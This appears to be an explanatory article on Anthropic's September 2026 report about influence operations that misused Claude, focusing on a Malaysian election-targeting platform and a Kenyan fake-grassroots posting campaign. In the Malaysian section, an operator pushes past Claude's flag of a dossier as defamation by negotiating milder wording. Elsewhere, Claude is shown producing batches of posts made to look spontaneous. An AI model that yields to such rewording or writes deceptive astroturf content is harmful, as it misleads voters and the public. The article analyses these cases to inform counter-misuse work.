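# Anthropic's September 2026 report on influence operations that used Claude in Malaysia, in Kenya and for the UAE

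## What did Anthropic publish in September 2026?

On 10 September 2026, the American AI developer Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report on people and organisations that used Claude, the company's family of large language models, to do harm. Anthropic's threat intelligence team, which looks for deliberate abuse of Claude, investigated the cases. Nine of the case studies concern influence operations, which are efforts to manipulate public discourse by deception. According to Anthropic, one targeted voters in Malaysia, another produced fake grassroots posts in Kenya, and a third served officials of the United Arab Emirates.

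### Scope and selection of cases

Anthropic's report is 154 pages long, according to Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas: surveillance, influence operations, cyber operations, work on conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud and other scams, and distillation. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes distillation as covertly extracting a model's capabilities to train a rival. The cases range from a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards to a group in northern Yemen that used it to work on guidance software for rockets. The chapter on influence operations, on pages 41 to 80 of the PDF edition, is the longest of the seven,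 slightly longer than the one on cyber operations.

The misuse involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, a distillation campaign, involved the Fable or Mythos-class models, which the Associated Press described as newer and more powerful (WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). All nine influence operations therefore used models below Anthropic's top tier.

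Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, and it states that they "aren't typical misuse". By contrast, its first threat report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), described its case studies as "representative of broader patterns". Nine hand-picked cases can show what some operators managed to do with Claude, but not how many people try this or what an ordinary attempt looks like. Anthropic could also choose only among operations it had caught. Four of the nine cases are state-linked, but that proportion reflects Anthropic's selection and is probably weak evidence of the share of all such operations that states run.

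### Terms

Anthropic defines an influence operation as an effort to manipulate political, civic or other public discourse with the intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence what people think or do, typically while hiding its origin, sponsor or coordination. Deception is the main criterion. A government that argues its case under its own name is doing ordinary public diplomacy, but hiring someone to argue the same case through a hundred invented citizens is an influence operation, even if every post is true. The word "typically" allows for borderline cases. In one of the nine cases, Russian state media outlets published under their own names, while the people supplying them disguised where particular claims had come from.

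In influence-as-a-service, a private firm sells influence operations to clients. Anthropic first described such a service in April 2025. The operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, and used Claude to decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. The arrangement suits clients who lack the skills to build such a network, or who want to be able to deny having built one. Tracing an operation to the firm that ran it also doesn't tell investigators who paid for it.

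In social media companies' rules, coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts working together while posing as independent people or organisations. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the policy that governs Facebook and Instagram, reserves the term for sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. The policy applies whatever the content or ideology, so a moderator can remove a network without deciding whether the political claims it spreads are false. Meta calls an operation foreign interference when the operators are in a different country from their audience. By that test, a platform run from Istanbul for Malaysian readers would count as foreign and the Kenyan campaign as domestic. However,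 the accounts Anthropic describes in the Malaysian case were on X, where Meta's rules do not apply.

Astroturfing means making organised messaging look like spontaneous public opinion. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) studied a campaign by South Korea's intelligence service and defined political astroturfing as centrally coordinated disinformation whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. A later paper by the same group, *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022), puts more weight on recruitment, describing a political actor who mimics genuine citizens by giving agents incentives to spread information. Astroturfing overlaps heavily with coordinated inauthentic behaviour, but a real person who posts a paid script from a personal account is astroturfing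 without any false identity. This matters in Kenya, where Anthropic describes a common pattern of agencies paying local influencers.

Each case in the report has a GTG number. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's internal label for an actor that misuses AI. One number can cover several actors. GTG-34001 covers three Iranian operations at three institutions, and GTG-24015 covers four accounts whose users worked for different Russian outlets. The report's nine case studies therefore describe somewhat more than nine separate operations.

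Attribution is a judgement about who ran or directed an operation, made with a stated degree of confidence. The method is fairly settled. Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024) sorts evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual kinds, and Microsoft's analysts then rate their confidence from low to high, using the terms of US intelligence agencies. Technical evidence might be a shared server, behavioural evidence might be a group of accounts that post the same text within minutes of each other, and contextual evidence might be a message that serves one party's known interests. NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026) uses the same three kinds and adds a spectrum of state responsibility, which is useful because "linked to a government" can describe anything from an operation the government directly ordered to one run by a sympathetic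 volunteer.

Anthropic grades its attributions less consistently. It uses "high confidence" in two of the nine influence cases. In the UAE case, the phrase applies to the link with government officials. In the Russian state-media case, it applies to a narrower claim, that the actors passed their output to state-owned and state-funded outlets. The wording is looser elsewhere, with "clear links" to a company in the Malaysian case and "plausibly aligned" with the ruling coalition in the Kenyan one.

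### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic used the Breakout Scale, a six-category framework, to rate how far each operation spread. Ben Nimmo, a long-standing investigator of influence operations, proposed the scale in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020) and refined it in a chapter for Smith, Bateman and Jackson's *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022). The examples below come from that chapter.

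The scale measures how many platforms carry an operation's content and how many communities see it, both of which an investigator can observe from outside while the operation is still running. A community is a group of like-minded people who get content from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. Platforms include traditional media and celebrities' statements as well as social networks.

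- Category One: the content stays in one community on one platform. Nimmo's example is a network of Twitter bots that repost one another while no one else reposts them. A large following does not raise the category if the followers already agree with the message.
- Category Two: the content either appears on several platforms without leaving its original community, or reaches several communities on a single platform. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums and typically drew no engagement from real users. Russia's Internet Research Agency did the reverse in October 2019, when it reached both conservatives and Black Lives Matter supporters in the United States, but only on Instagram.
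- Category Three: the content is on several platforms and reaches several communities. The pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage got this far in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and Venezuela began to pick up its Twitter and YouTube posts.
- Category Four: mainstream media report the content uncritically. In 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* embedded two tweets from Internet Research Agency accounts in an article on the backlash against Starbucks's plan to hire refugees. A newspaper need not endorse a claim for this to count, because the article still carries it to new readers.
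- Category Five: a celebrity or politician amplifies the content. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, did so when he presented trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online, weeks before a general election.
- Category Six: the operation triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence. Pakistan's government summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event that a network called Indian Chronicles had staged. In the 2022 version Nimmo also counts a credible risk of real-world effects, provided the operators show both the intent and the apparent ability to cause them.

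An operation's rating can change, so Nimmo recommends treating a long campaign as a series of moments, each with its own category. Secondary Infektion, for example, was nearly always in Category Two but once jumped to Category Five.

He is also careful to call what he measures "potential impact". Content may not persuade the people who see it, and finding out whether it did takes far more data than an investigator has at the time. Anthropic is less careful and introduces the scale as a way to evaluate the impact of each operation.

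The scale was also built around content that seeks a wide audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that it works poorly for operations that do not need wide exposure. Anthropic had made a similar remark about its own first influence case in 2025. A dossier written for a few officials could do a good deal of damage and still be rated Category One.

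### The nine influence cases

The table follows Anthropic's own account of who ran each operation, whom it addressed and how far it spread.

| Case | Actor | Audience | Attribution | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-04001 | Russian-speaking operator in Bangui | Central African Republic | Russian state-directed; operator linked to Politology, an influence branch of the Wagner Group and its successor, Africa Corps | Four |
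| GTG-54002 | Operator of about 70 fake news sites | Six continents, chiefly the US, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo | LKM Company, a French advertising agency; clients unidentified, no evidence of government direction | Two |
| GTG-84005 | Operator of a commercial election platform | Malaysian voters | "Clear links" to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company | Two |
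| GTG-24015 | Four individual users doing newsroom work | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's global audience | High confidence that the output went to Russian state-owned and state-funded media | None given |
| GTG-34001 | Three Iranian accounts | Iranians and foreign audiences in several languages | People working within or for three named state propaganda institutions | Three |
| GTG-54006 | One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh | Rural supporters of the Awami League, a party now out of power | The individual; no proof that the party directed or funded the work | Three |
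| GTG-84006 | At least four staff of Iranian opposition media | Iranians at home and abroad | Linked to the exiled opposition group MEK and its political front, the NCRI; central control unverified | Two |
| GTG-54004 | One operator who also marketed retail brands | Kenyan public | Domestic; plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, organisation unidentified | One |
| GTG-84002 | One operator with a private AI platform | Social media users, UN bodies and senior UAE officials | High confidence in a link to UAE government officials | Three |

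No case reached Category Five or Six. The operation in the Central African Republic, which had a radio station to broadcast its material, received the highest rating. The unrated Russian case also relied on established outlets. Anthropic reports only scattered results for it, ranging from a Telegram post with roughly 2,000 views to copy that a broadcaster aired.

Anthropic says it placed the UAE operation in Nimmo's Category Three because it ran across several social media platforms. Nimmo's definition also requires spread across several communities, so the reason Anthropic gives would support only a Category Two rating. Anthropic may have had evidence of a wider spread that it did not cite, but the one-step difference between the UAE and Malaysian ratings is weak evidence that one operation spread further than the other.

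The Malaysian, Kenyan and UAE cases are useful to compare because their apparent sponsors differ so much: a foreign firm with a commercial interest, a local marketer and a government.

In Malaysia, the operators of a platform sold as a political service used Claude to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. They also used it to run about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site, and to fabricate dossiers on an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

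The Kenyan operator had Claude turn ready-made talking points into batches of 50 posts. The posts praised the energy minister and portrayed the opposition coalition as falling apart before the 2027 general election.

The UAE-linked operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts against the Muslim Brotherhood, a transnational Islamist movement. It also wrote testimony for other people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and compiled dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs, the independent experts the Council appoints to examine a country or theme.

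## How did the platform aimed at Malaysian voters work?

Anthropic removed one Claude account behind GTG-84005, the Malaysian operation. The account's user had built tools for most stages of a covert election campaign. Malaysia was the primary target, and Anthropic names no other target country.

The evidence that the operators built these tools is much stronger than the evidence that they used them together on voters. Some parts left public traces, such as a website and the profiles of fake accounts. For other parts, Anthropic describes what Claude helped make but not how anyone used them in a campaign.

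### Race, religion and royalty

The operators built their targeting around race, religion and royalty, which Malaysians often call the "3Rs". The constitution ties the three closely together, so a dispute about one easily spreads to the others.

In the 2020 census, Malays and other indigenous groups, together known as Bumiputera, made up about 69% of citizens, Chinese Malaysians 23% and Indian Malaysians 7%. Article 153 of the constitution makes the king responsible for safeguarding the "special position" of Malays and of the natives of Sabah and Sarawak, the two states on Borneo. In practice, this means reserving shares of public-service posts, scholarships and business licences for them. Governments greatly extended these preferences after deadly riots between Malays and Chinese in May 1969. Supporters see the preferences as a remedy for poverty left by colonial rule, while many Chinese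 and Indian Malaysians see them as discrimination with no end date.

Malaysia's religious divisions largely match its ethnic ones. The constitution defines a Malay as, among other things, a person who professes Islam, and it makes Islam the religion of the federation while allowing the practice of others. A politician can therefore present a slight to Islam as a slight to Malays. Small incidents can prompt such claims. In March 2024, shoppers found socks printed with the word "Allah" at a branch of KK Mart, a convenience-store chain with a Chinese Malaysian founder. The youth chief of UMNO, a large Malay party, led calls for a boycott, and attackers threw petrol bombs at several branches.

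Nine of Malaysia's thirteen states have hereditary Malay rulers, who elect a king from among themselves for a five-year term. The rulers also head the Islamic faith in their own states, so criticism of a palace can look like an attack on Malays and on Islam. The Sedition Act punishes speech that stirs up hatred or contempt against a ruler, so accusing an opponent of disrespecting royalty is serious.

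These divisions shaped the current government. In the general election of November 2022, Anwar Ibrahim's multi-ethnic coalition, Pakatan Harapan, won 82 of the 222 seats. Perikatan Nasional, a coalition whose voters are mostly Malay and Muslim, won 74. No coalition had a majority, and after several days of negotiation the king appointed Anwar prime minister of a government that included former rivals. The next general election is due by early 2028.

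Each seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, and the ethnic make-up of constituencies varies widely. A promise that wins votes in a rural Malay seat may lose them in a mixed urban one. A campaign would pay for seat-by-seat profiles because it could use them to decide where to send each message and which voters to keep it from.

### Voter profiles

According to Anthropic, the operators loaded real census and electoral data and millions of real voter records into the platform, and used Claude to build a targeting system covering all 222 constituencies. They used profiles to identify the places where race, religion and royalty were likely to divide people.

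Census figures show a constituency's ethnic and religious make-up, and past results show who won it and by how much. Together they are enough to identify a mixed seat that a few thousand votes could swing, without information about any particular person. Voter records could also make it possible to target neighbourhoods or individuals, depending on what they contained.

Anthropic does not say what the records contain or where the operators got them. About 21 million people were on the electoral roll in 2022, so "millions" could mean a modest share of the electorate or most of it. Parties and candidates can obtain the roll legally, but stolen databases of Malaysians' personal details have also circulated online. The records could have come from a client with a copy of the roll, which would be evidence of who the client was, or from a criminal seller with no interest in politics.

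Koh (2026), in *Turkish firm offered AI-driven 'political ops' tool targeting Malaysia, Anthropic finds*, described the purpose as micro-targeting, or fitting messages to small groups of voters. Anthropic likewise writes that the operators used the platform to profile and target voters constituency by constituency, but it does not describe any message written for a particular constituency or how such a message would have reached its residents. The fake accounts were on X, where ordinary posts are not limited to one constituency. Delivering a different message to each constituency would have needed another channel, such as paid advertising, local chat groups or canvassers. The profiles are therefore good evidence of what the platform could offer a campaign, but much weaker evidence that Malaysian voters received tailored propaganda.

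### Fake accounts and artificial views

The platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, according to Anthropic. Each account imitated an ordinary user for a while before the operators used it, and the software regularly changed technical details that might have exposed the network. Screenshots in Anthropic's report show some of the accounts sharing the platform's content.

The fake accounts seem to have been used mainly to raise like and view counts. The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having Claude write and run software, to build dashboards for managing them. Users could set the total number of artificial views for each "target", meaning an account the operator wanted to promote. The dashboards also tracked the likes and views that the fake accounts had generated for each target. For one senior government official's account, they recorded figures in the millions,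 which Anthropic could not verify because they came from the operator's own tools.

Buying views is a cruder technique than the one used by the influence-as-a-service operator from April 2025, who had Claude choose how each account responded to individual posts. It requires no arguments or convincing personality. X displays a view count on each post, so inflated counts make a politician look as if he has a large audience, and journalists or party colleagues may believe them.

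Views are also easy to sell because a client can watch the count rise, whereas a change in voters' opinions is hard to measure and even harder to attribute to a contractor. The client may be deceived too, since a high view count does not mean that any voter saw the post.

### Malaysia Pulse

The platform also ran a news site called Malaysia Pulse, whose domain dates from 10 May 2026, less than four months before the period covered by Anthropic's report ended in August. A linked YouTube channel posted only one video.

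Anthropic says the site got its articles from two sources. Software collected genuine reporting from Malaysian news organisations, and Claude rewrote each piece several times before the site published it under the name of an invented journalist. The site also took articles from the Chinese state outlets Xinhua and CGTN, the Russian state outlets Sputnik and RIA, and TV BRICS, which Anthropic groups with the others as state-aligned. It removed the state attribution and presented these articles as independent Malaysian journalism.

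Anthropic calls Malaysia Pulse a fake news outlet, but by its account many of the stories began as real reporting. The clearest deception was about who had produced them. Anthropic says explicitly that the operators in the French case, GTG-54002, rewrote real stories to give them a political slant, but it doesn't say this about Malaysia Pulse. A rewritten court report, for example, might have been accurate except for the reporter's name.

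Removing the state attribution does more damage because readers lose the information they need to discount the source, even if every sentence in the article is accurate. For example, China and Malaysia have competing claims in the South China Sea, and a reader would probably judge an article on that dispute differently under Xinhua's name than under a Malaysian byline.

It is less clear why a platform for Malaysian elections would carry this material. A client may have wanted it there. Perhaps more likely, the new site needed a steady supply of articles to look like a working newsroom, and state media publish many. Anthropic does not attribute the operation to Russia or China, and the presence of articles from their state media is not enough evidence to do so. An established-looking site would also have been a convenient place to plant a story against an opponent, although Anthropic does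 not report that the operators used Malaysia Pulse this way.

### The dossiers

The operators used Claude to draft and revise documents made to look like intelligence reports on an opposition politician and on civil-society organisations. Readers may find an accusation in this format more credible because they assume an intelligence agency has investigated it. Anthropic does not name the politician or the organisations. It also does not say whether the operators published the documents, gave them to a client or left them unused.

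Anthropic writes in its introduction to the case that the allegations "were entirely made up by the actors". In its list of key findings, it makes the considerably weaker claim that the operators generated allegations against named individuals for which Claude's own research "could find no corroboration".

An uncorroborated allegation may still be true. Claude's search of public sources may have found nothing because nobody had reported the matter, or because the evidence was in private records. To know that someone invented an allegation, an investigator needs evidence about how it was written. Anthropic may well have such evidence, because the account's history would show it if the operator had asked Claude to think of something damaging and then put the answer into a dossier. But Anthropic doesn't describe any such exchange, and the only check it reports is Claude's search.

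The two claims are compatible, since an invented allegation would normally lack corroboration too. There is also other evidence of bad faith. Claude identified one document as material for political defamation, and the operator responded by negotiating milder wording. Still, the published evidence supports calling the allegations unsubstantiated, while calling them invented relies on Anthropic's reading of material it has not released.

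### The seller

Anthropic reports "clear links" between the platform and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, and says the company sold access to it as a service. The operators outwardly presented the product as a defensive tool for cyber intelligence and for countering disinformation, but in their own documentation they called it a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

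The defensive label helped disguise the product's purpose. A legitimate company that tracks disinformation also collects posts, maps networks of accounts and produces reports on political actors, so much of the software would look similar from outside. A ministry or bank that would never sign a contract for fake voters might also readily buy "cyber intelligence". The term "military-grade" is advertising and is little evidence of how well the product worked.

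Anthropic does not explain what the links to the company were. They could be anything from a payment in the company's name to an employee's email address, and these would support different conclusions, since an employee working privately for an outside client would also create a link. Anthropic evidently concluded that the company itself was the seller, but does not say how confident it is.

The company's position is also unclear. 12punto's *Anthropic'ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026) reported that a firm called BBS Teknoloji rejected the accusation. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic'ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* reported that the Turkish company named in the case denied involvement and blamed a similarity of names. That explanation seems plausible, because "bilişim teknolojileri" means "information technologies" and BBS is a short set of initials. If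 BBS Teknoloji is a separate business, its denial does not answer the accusation against BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, but if both names belong to one business, the company is saying Anthropic identified the wrong firm. A company registration number would help settle this, but the indicators Anthropic lists for the case are domains, server addresses, code repositories, fake accounts and the news channel.

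In the Turkish press, Samanyolu Haber's *Türkiye bağlantılı şirketten Malezya seçimlerinde akıl almaz oyunlar* (2026) found that BBS advertises cybersecurity services for public institutions, banks, energy companies, aviation and telecommunications, but does not name its public-sector customers. That profile would fit a seller of the platform Anthropic describes or an unrelated cybersecurity firm with a similar name equally well. The article cites no statement from Turkish authorities and adds that Anthropic did not report any use of the platform on behalf of a person or institution in Turkey.

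### The contract with the regulator

Anthropic says the operator also pursued a contract with Malaysia's national communications regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC). Anthropic says it found no evidence that the attempt succeeded.

Anthropic found no evidence that the operator's attempt to win a contract had succeeded, as Haizan reported in *Laporan Anthropic* (2026). Some coverage said instead that the attempt had failed, including CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026), whose summary stated that the operator "unsuccessfully pursued a contract". Anthropic did not claim this. It could examine what the operator did with Claude, but it would not necessarily see an email to the regulator, a meeting in Kuala Lumpur or a contract signed through a local reseller.

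Anthropic also does not say what the operator was offering. MCMC polices harmful online content and runs a fact-checking site, so a product advertised as a defence against disinformation would have been a natural offer. An official could have read such a proposal without knowing about the fake accounts. The operator may also never have made a proposal, since "pursued" could mean anything from drafting a sales presentation to negotiating a price.

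MCMC responded on 11 September, the day after Anthropic published. Haizan reports that the regulator said it was not involved in any activity or dealings of the kind described, and that the matter was outside its functions and mandate. Utusan Malaysia's *MCMC nafi manipulasi sentimen politik* (2026) presented this as a denial that MCMC had taken part in influencing political sentiment, which Anthropic had not accused it of doing. The denial of "dealings" is more relevant to the question of the contract, and on a natural reading it rules out a signed agreement. It leaves open whether a salesman ever approached the regulator, which MCMC could presumably check in its own correspondence.

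### The unknown client

Anthropic says that BBS sold access to the platform, which implies at least one customer. It does not name a customer, describe any payment or say which election the work was for.

The best-known clue is a request for one million artificial views on the account of the sitting prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. Anthropic describes the request as "in support of" him, but that doesn't identify who asked or paid for the views, since anyone can buy views for a public account without its owner's knowledge. If the platform's own accounts were to supply the views, each would have had to supply roughly a thousand. Anthropic does not report whether the operator delivered them.

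Mazrul (2026), in *Amirudin dodges call for Anwar to address fake social media support allegations*, wrote of allegations linking Prime Minister Anwar to an effort to generate fake support for himself. That wording suggests that he took part, which goes beyond Anthropic's finding. 12punto, by contrast, reported that Anthropic had found no evidence that Anwar, his party or the government ordered the operation, and Samanyolu Haber gave a similar account. Anthropic's published description of the case does not implicate Anwar, but it also contains no such statement about a lack of evidence, although Anthropic makes similar statements about the French and Bangladeshi operations.

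12punto also reported that Anthropic could not confirm whether anyone had generated the million views. The closest caveat in Anthropic's text is instead about the dashboard figures for a senior government official. Anthropic doesn't name the official, who could be the prime minister.

The work Anthropic describes leans towards the government. The operators promoted the prime minister and a senior official, who may be the same person, and prepared dossiers against an opposition politician. They may have been working for a paying client on the government's side, who could be anyone from a party official to a wealthy supporter acting alone. Another possibility is that the seller had no Malaysian client yet and was trying to win one. A demonstration that made the prime minister look popular would be a sensible way to attract people around him, and the approach to MCMC shows that the operator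 wanted public-sector business. This second possibility would also explain the platform's breadth and the near-empty YouTube channel, since a seller would need to show potential clients every feature and could do so without an audience.

The published evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Payment records or the account history behind the request for views might. If the instruction came from a customer, Anthropic or the seller may have a message that shows it. If the operator typed in a round number to test the dashboard, the surrounding work on the software would probably show that.

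On 16 September, *Siasat segera siapa biayai operasi politik AI* (Abd. Halim, 2026) reported a call for the Malaysian government to investigate the alleged foreign interference and identify who had financed and directed it. Wan Saiful Wan Jan, a Perikatan Nasional member of parliament, raised the allegations in the lower house on 21 October. Amirudin Shari, a vice-president of Anwar's party, PKR, declined to say whether the prime minister should address them. According to Mazrul, he said any explanation was for "the parties involved" to give. Neither Anwar nor his office appears to have given one by then. *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (Morden, 2026) reported that MCMC's own inquiry had made no progress by 23 November and that the regulator was still waiting for Anthropic to respond.

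## What did the Kenyan operation do before the 2027 election?

GTG-54004, the Kenyan operation, was far simpler than the Malaysian platform. Anthropic describes no voter database, news site or dashboard. Over several sessions, one person had Claude write political posts in batches of 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous remarks by ordinary Kenyans. Anthropic found the account after a tip from OpenAI and rated the operation Category One on the Breakout Scale.

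Kenya's constitution sets general elections for the second Tuesday of August in every fifth year, so the next one is on 10 August 2027. Anthropic had disrupted the operation by the end of August 2026, so the operator was active about a year or more before polling day.

### One batch, step by step

The operator decided on the political message before using Claude. For a batch on electricity prices, the operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags such as #PowerReliefKE. Claude expanded these into 50 posts, each with a character count, and formatted them for more than one platform. The counts matter because X limits a standard post to 280 characters. In several sessions, Claude also put the posts into a small interactive tool that could copy them all at once.

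Sometimes the operator gave Claude 50 drafted topics or tweets and asked it to refine them and make them sound more human. Anthropic concludes that Claude mainly helped the operator produce content in volume and make it appear authentic.

Using 50 versions of a message makes coordination harder to spot. X's moderators or an attentive reader can find 50 accounts posting the same sentence with one search, but if one account mentions a shop's freezer, another jokes about last month's bill and a third thanks the minister, they could pass for three people with the same opinion. (These examples are invented because Anthropic does not reproduce a batch.) The disguise seems to have been imperfect, because Anthropic describes the campaign as pushing "identical, unified messages" about the tariff across different conversations.

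Anthropic gives much less detail about what happened after Claude produced the posts. It published screenshots of fake accounts amplifying content about the energy minister, and it says the activity stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform. It does not say who controlled the accounts or how many batches they posted, and it doesn't mention any software for automatic posting, so someone probably copied the text over by hand. Fifty posts to copy and paste would be much more useful to someone supplying a group of posters than to someone with a single account. That would fit a campaign using paid influencers, although Anthropic doesn't report seeing anyone receive the posts.

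The operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise Kenyan retail brands. In one example, the operator had Claude turn a promotional broadcast, an advertisement written for many recipients, into tweets that looked organic, with a link in every fifth post. A batch of 50 would contain ten links, and the other 40 posts were presumably there to make those ten look less like advertising. The links also let the shop count how many people clicked. Anthropic mentions no links in the political posts, so a political client would have had to judge the work by cruder signs, such as whether a hashtag trended.

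### Praise for the energy minister

Many of the posts praised Opiyo Wandayi, Kenya's minister (officially "Cabinet Secretary") for Energy and Petroleum, for stopping an increase in electricity prices. Wandayi was a leading opposition member of parliament until July 2024, when President William Ruto brought him and several party colleagues into the cabinet after mass protests against new taxes.

The posts praising Wandayi referred to a real event, the withdrawal of a proposed electricity tariff. Kenya Power, the national electricity distributor, applied on 31 March 2026 for a review of its retail tariffs. On 3 June, according to the Ministry of Energy's *Ministry of Energy Withdraws Proposed Retail Electricity Tariff* (2026), Wandayi announced the withdrawal of the application and said the existing tariffs would stay in force. The posts presumably date from that day or later.

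Anthropic calls the increase "scheduled", which makes the minister's intervention sound more dramatic than it was. Kenya Power had asked for new tariffs for the year starting 1 July, and the application was still a proposal when he announced its withdrawal. The state owns just over half of Kenya Power, so the posts gave a minister credit for stopping an increase that a state-controlled company had requested.

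Lawi (2026), in *Kenyans spared higher power bills after government pulls tariff review*, described the decision as temporary relief for consumers after a spike in inflation and another rise in fuel prices. But Mwanaspoti's *State freezes electricity price review, hurting Kenya Power funding plans* reported that it would probably derail efforts to raise more money for the utilities, which raised questions about whether they could deliver key projects. Some members of the public probably worried about blackouts or postponed connections, but someone writing a batch from one client's talking points would have no reason to include those concerns.

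### Claims that the opposition was splitting

The operator's other message was that the United Opposition, an alliance of parties that hope to defeat Ruto in 2027, was breaking apart. The posts targeted Rigathi Gachagua and Uhuru Kenyatta in particular. Gachagua was Ruto's deputy president until parliament removed him in October 2024, after the two men fell out, and he now leads the Democracy for the Citizens Party. Kenyatta was president from 2013 to 2022 and has ties to the Jubilee Party, another member of the alliance. Techweez's *Claude Used to Push Pro-Government Propaganda in Kenya* (2026) described both as increasingly critical of Ruto's government.

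This message also had some basis in fact. Mwakilishi, a Kenyan news site, reported that Gachagua's deputy party leader had accused Jubilee of working with Ruto's party to weaken Gachagua in the Mount Kenya region, his base. People Daily's *United Opposition crisis?* (2026) reported that the alliance's leaders, at a rally and in a radio interview in April 2026, accused Ruto of planting moles among them but insisted that the alliance was intact.

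A newspaper columnist could therefore have argued in good faith that the opposition was falling apart. Anthropic doesn't say that the posts contained invented quotations or events, so the deception it documents is mainly about who was speaking. One person typed the conclusion into a prompt, and the posts were meant to make readers think that many Kenyans had reached it independently.

Other people used forgeries to spread the same theme. In October 2025, according to a fact-check in allAfrica's *Kenya*, fake graphics with the branding of the Standard, Nation Africa, Citizen Digital and other Kenyan outlets claimed that the opposition was crumbling. allAfrica also carried a fact-check of an invented news article, dated 17 August 2026, which claimed that opposition leaders secretly wanted Gachagua off the ballot. Anthropic does not link GTG-54004 to either forgery.

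Forgeries like these are easier to expose than fake grassroots posts, because a newspaper can say that it never published an article. To expose an anonymous post claiming that the opposition is finished, someone has to show that the Kenyan who supposedly wrote it doesn't exist.

### Elkins Marketer and Kenya's paid influencers

The operator did the retail work under a marketing persona, which Anthropic gives as "SHANKI"/"Elkins Marketer". Anthropic does not say whether this was a registered business, a freelancer's trading name or a label on an account. Elsewhere in the chapter, it writes that working advertising or marketing firms ran two of the nine operations alongside ordinary commercial work. One must be the French agency LKM Company, and the other is presumably the Kenyan case. If so, Anthropic considers Elkins Marketer a working firm, although the case study mentions only a single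 actor and a persona.

The operation did both retail and political work, which led Anthropic to mention Kenya's paid influencers. Independent researchers had documented this trade several years earlier.

Odanga Madung and Brian Obilo did the most detailed investigation of this market, for the Mozilla Foundation. Over four weeks, they interviewed several influencers who received regular payments and detailed instructions about what to tweet and when. They also examined more than 10,000 tweets and 2,000 accounts that had behaved inauthentically, and concluded that the campaigns had manipulated Twitter's trending algorithm. The paid posts defended Kenyatta, then president, over the Pandora Papers, a 2021 leak of offshore financial records that included companies linked to his family. Five years later, GTG-54004 was attacking him, as one would expect of a market that serves whoever is paying.

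DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) describes a closer precedent. DFRLab, an Atlantic Council research group that studies online manipulation, examined X hashtags used to discredit Kenya's anti-government protesters. The accounts posted similar or identical text within short periods, with images that appeared to be AI-generated. More than 50 of the accounts seemed to belong to an initiative by a marketing firm that hires influencers to promote all kinds of online campaigns. So marketing firms were apparently combining politics, advertising and AI in Kenya at least 18 months before Wandayi's announcement.

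These studies make Anthropic's account more believable because they describe the same kind of business and rely on different evidence, but they don't confirm that this particular operator paid anyone. They also suggest that Claude could have replaced the person who writes the lines influencers receive, since it can produce 50 variations in one session. Those variations would also help avoid the identical text that DFRLab noticed as a weakness.

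The operation may have been small even for this market. It would have taken 200 batches of 50 posts to match the 10,000 tweets that Madung and Obilo studied. "Several sessions" suggests far fewer, although a session could have produced more than one batch.

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, has described a highly professional "disinformation industry" in earlier Kenyan elections. The foundation partly blames this industry for voter apathy in 2022, when turnout was the lowest since 2002. That link is hard to establish, since voters have many other reasons to stay at home.

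### Who was behind it?

Anthropic has not identified the people or organisation behind the operation. It calls the operator "pro-government" in the chapter's introduction, but in the case study it says only that the tone and hashtags suggest the network was "plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition". It found no evidence of government involvement and says the activity appears consistent with an entirely domestic operation.

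These statements are compatible. "Pro-government" describes what the posts argued, and a private person can praise a minister without the minister knowing. But Anthropic's evidence for alignment comes entirely from the content, which in Microsoft's terms is contextual evidence. Anthropic reports no technical evidence that connects the operator to a party. When a marketer writes to order, the tone of the posts is better evidence of what the client wanted than of the marketer's own loyalties. If there was no client yet, the tone shows only what the marketer thought would sell.

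Anthropic also argues that the operator used one playbook both to promote the government and to undermine its opponents, which it considers consistent with "a single, coordinated electoral communications effort". This argument is weakened by the operator's use of the same playbook for shops. The playbook evidently belonged to the operator and would have turned up in work for any client, including two unrelated political ones. Still, both messages helped the same side, which is moderately good evidence of a common purpose.

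Even then, the client was not necessarily a party or a campaign team. An ally of Wandayi might have wanted to raise his standing within the government, where he is a relative newcomer from a rival party, or a business owner might have wanted his goodwill. A coalition strategist would have had more reason than either to attack Gachagua and Kenyatta, but a marketer could easily have had more than one customer.

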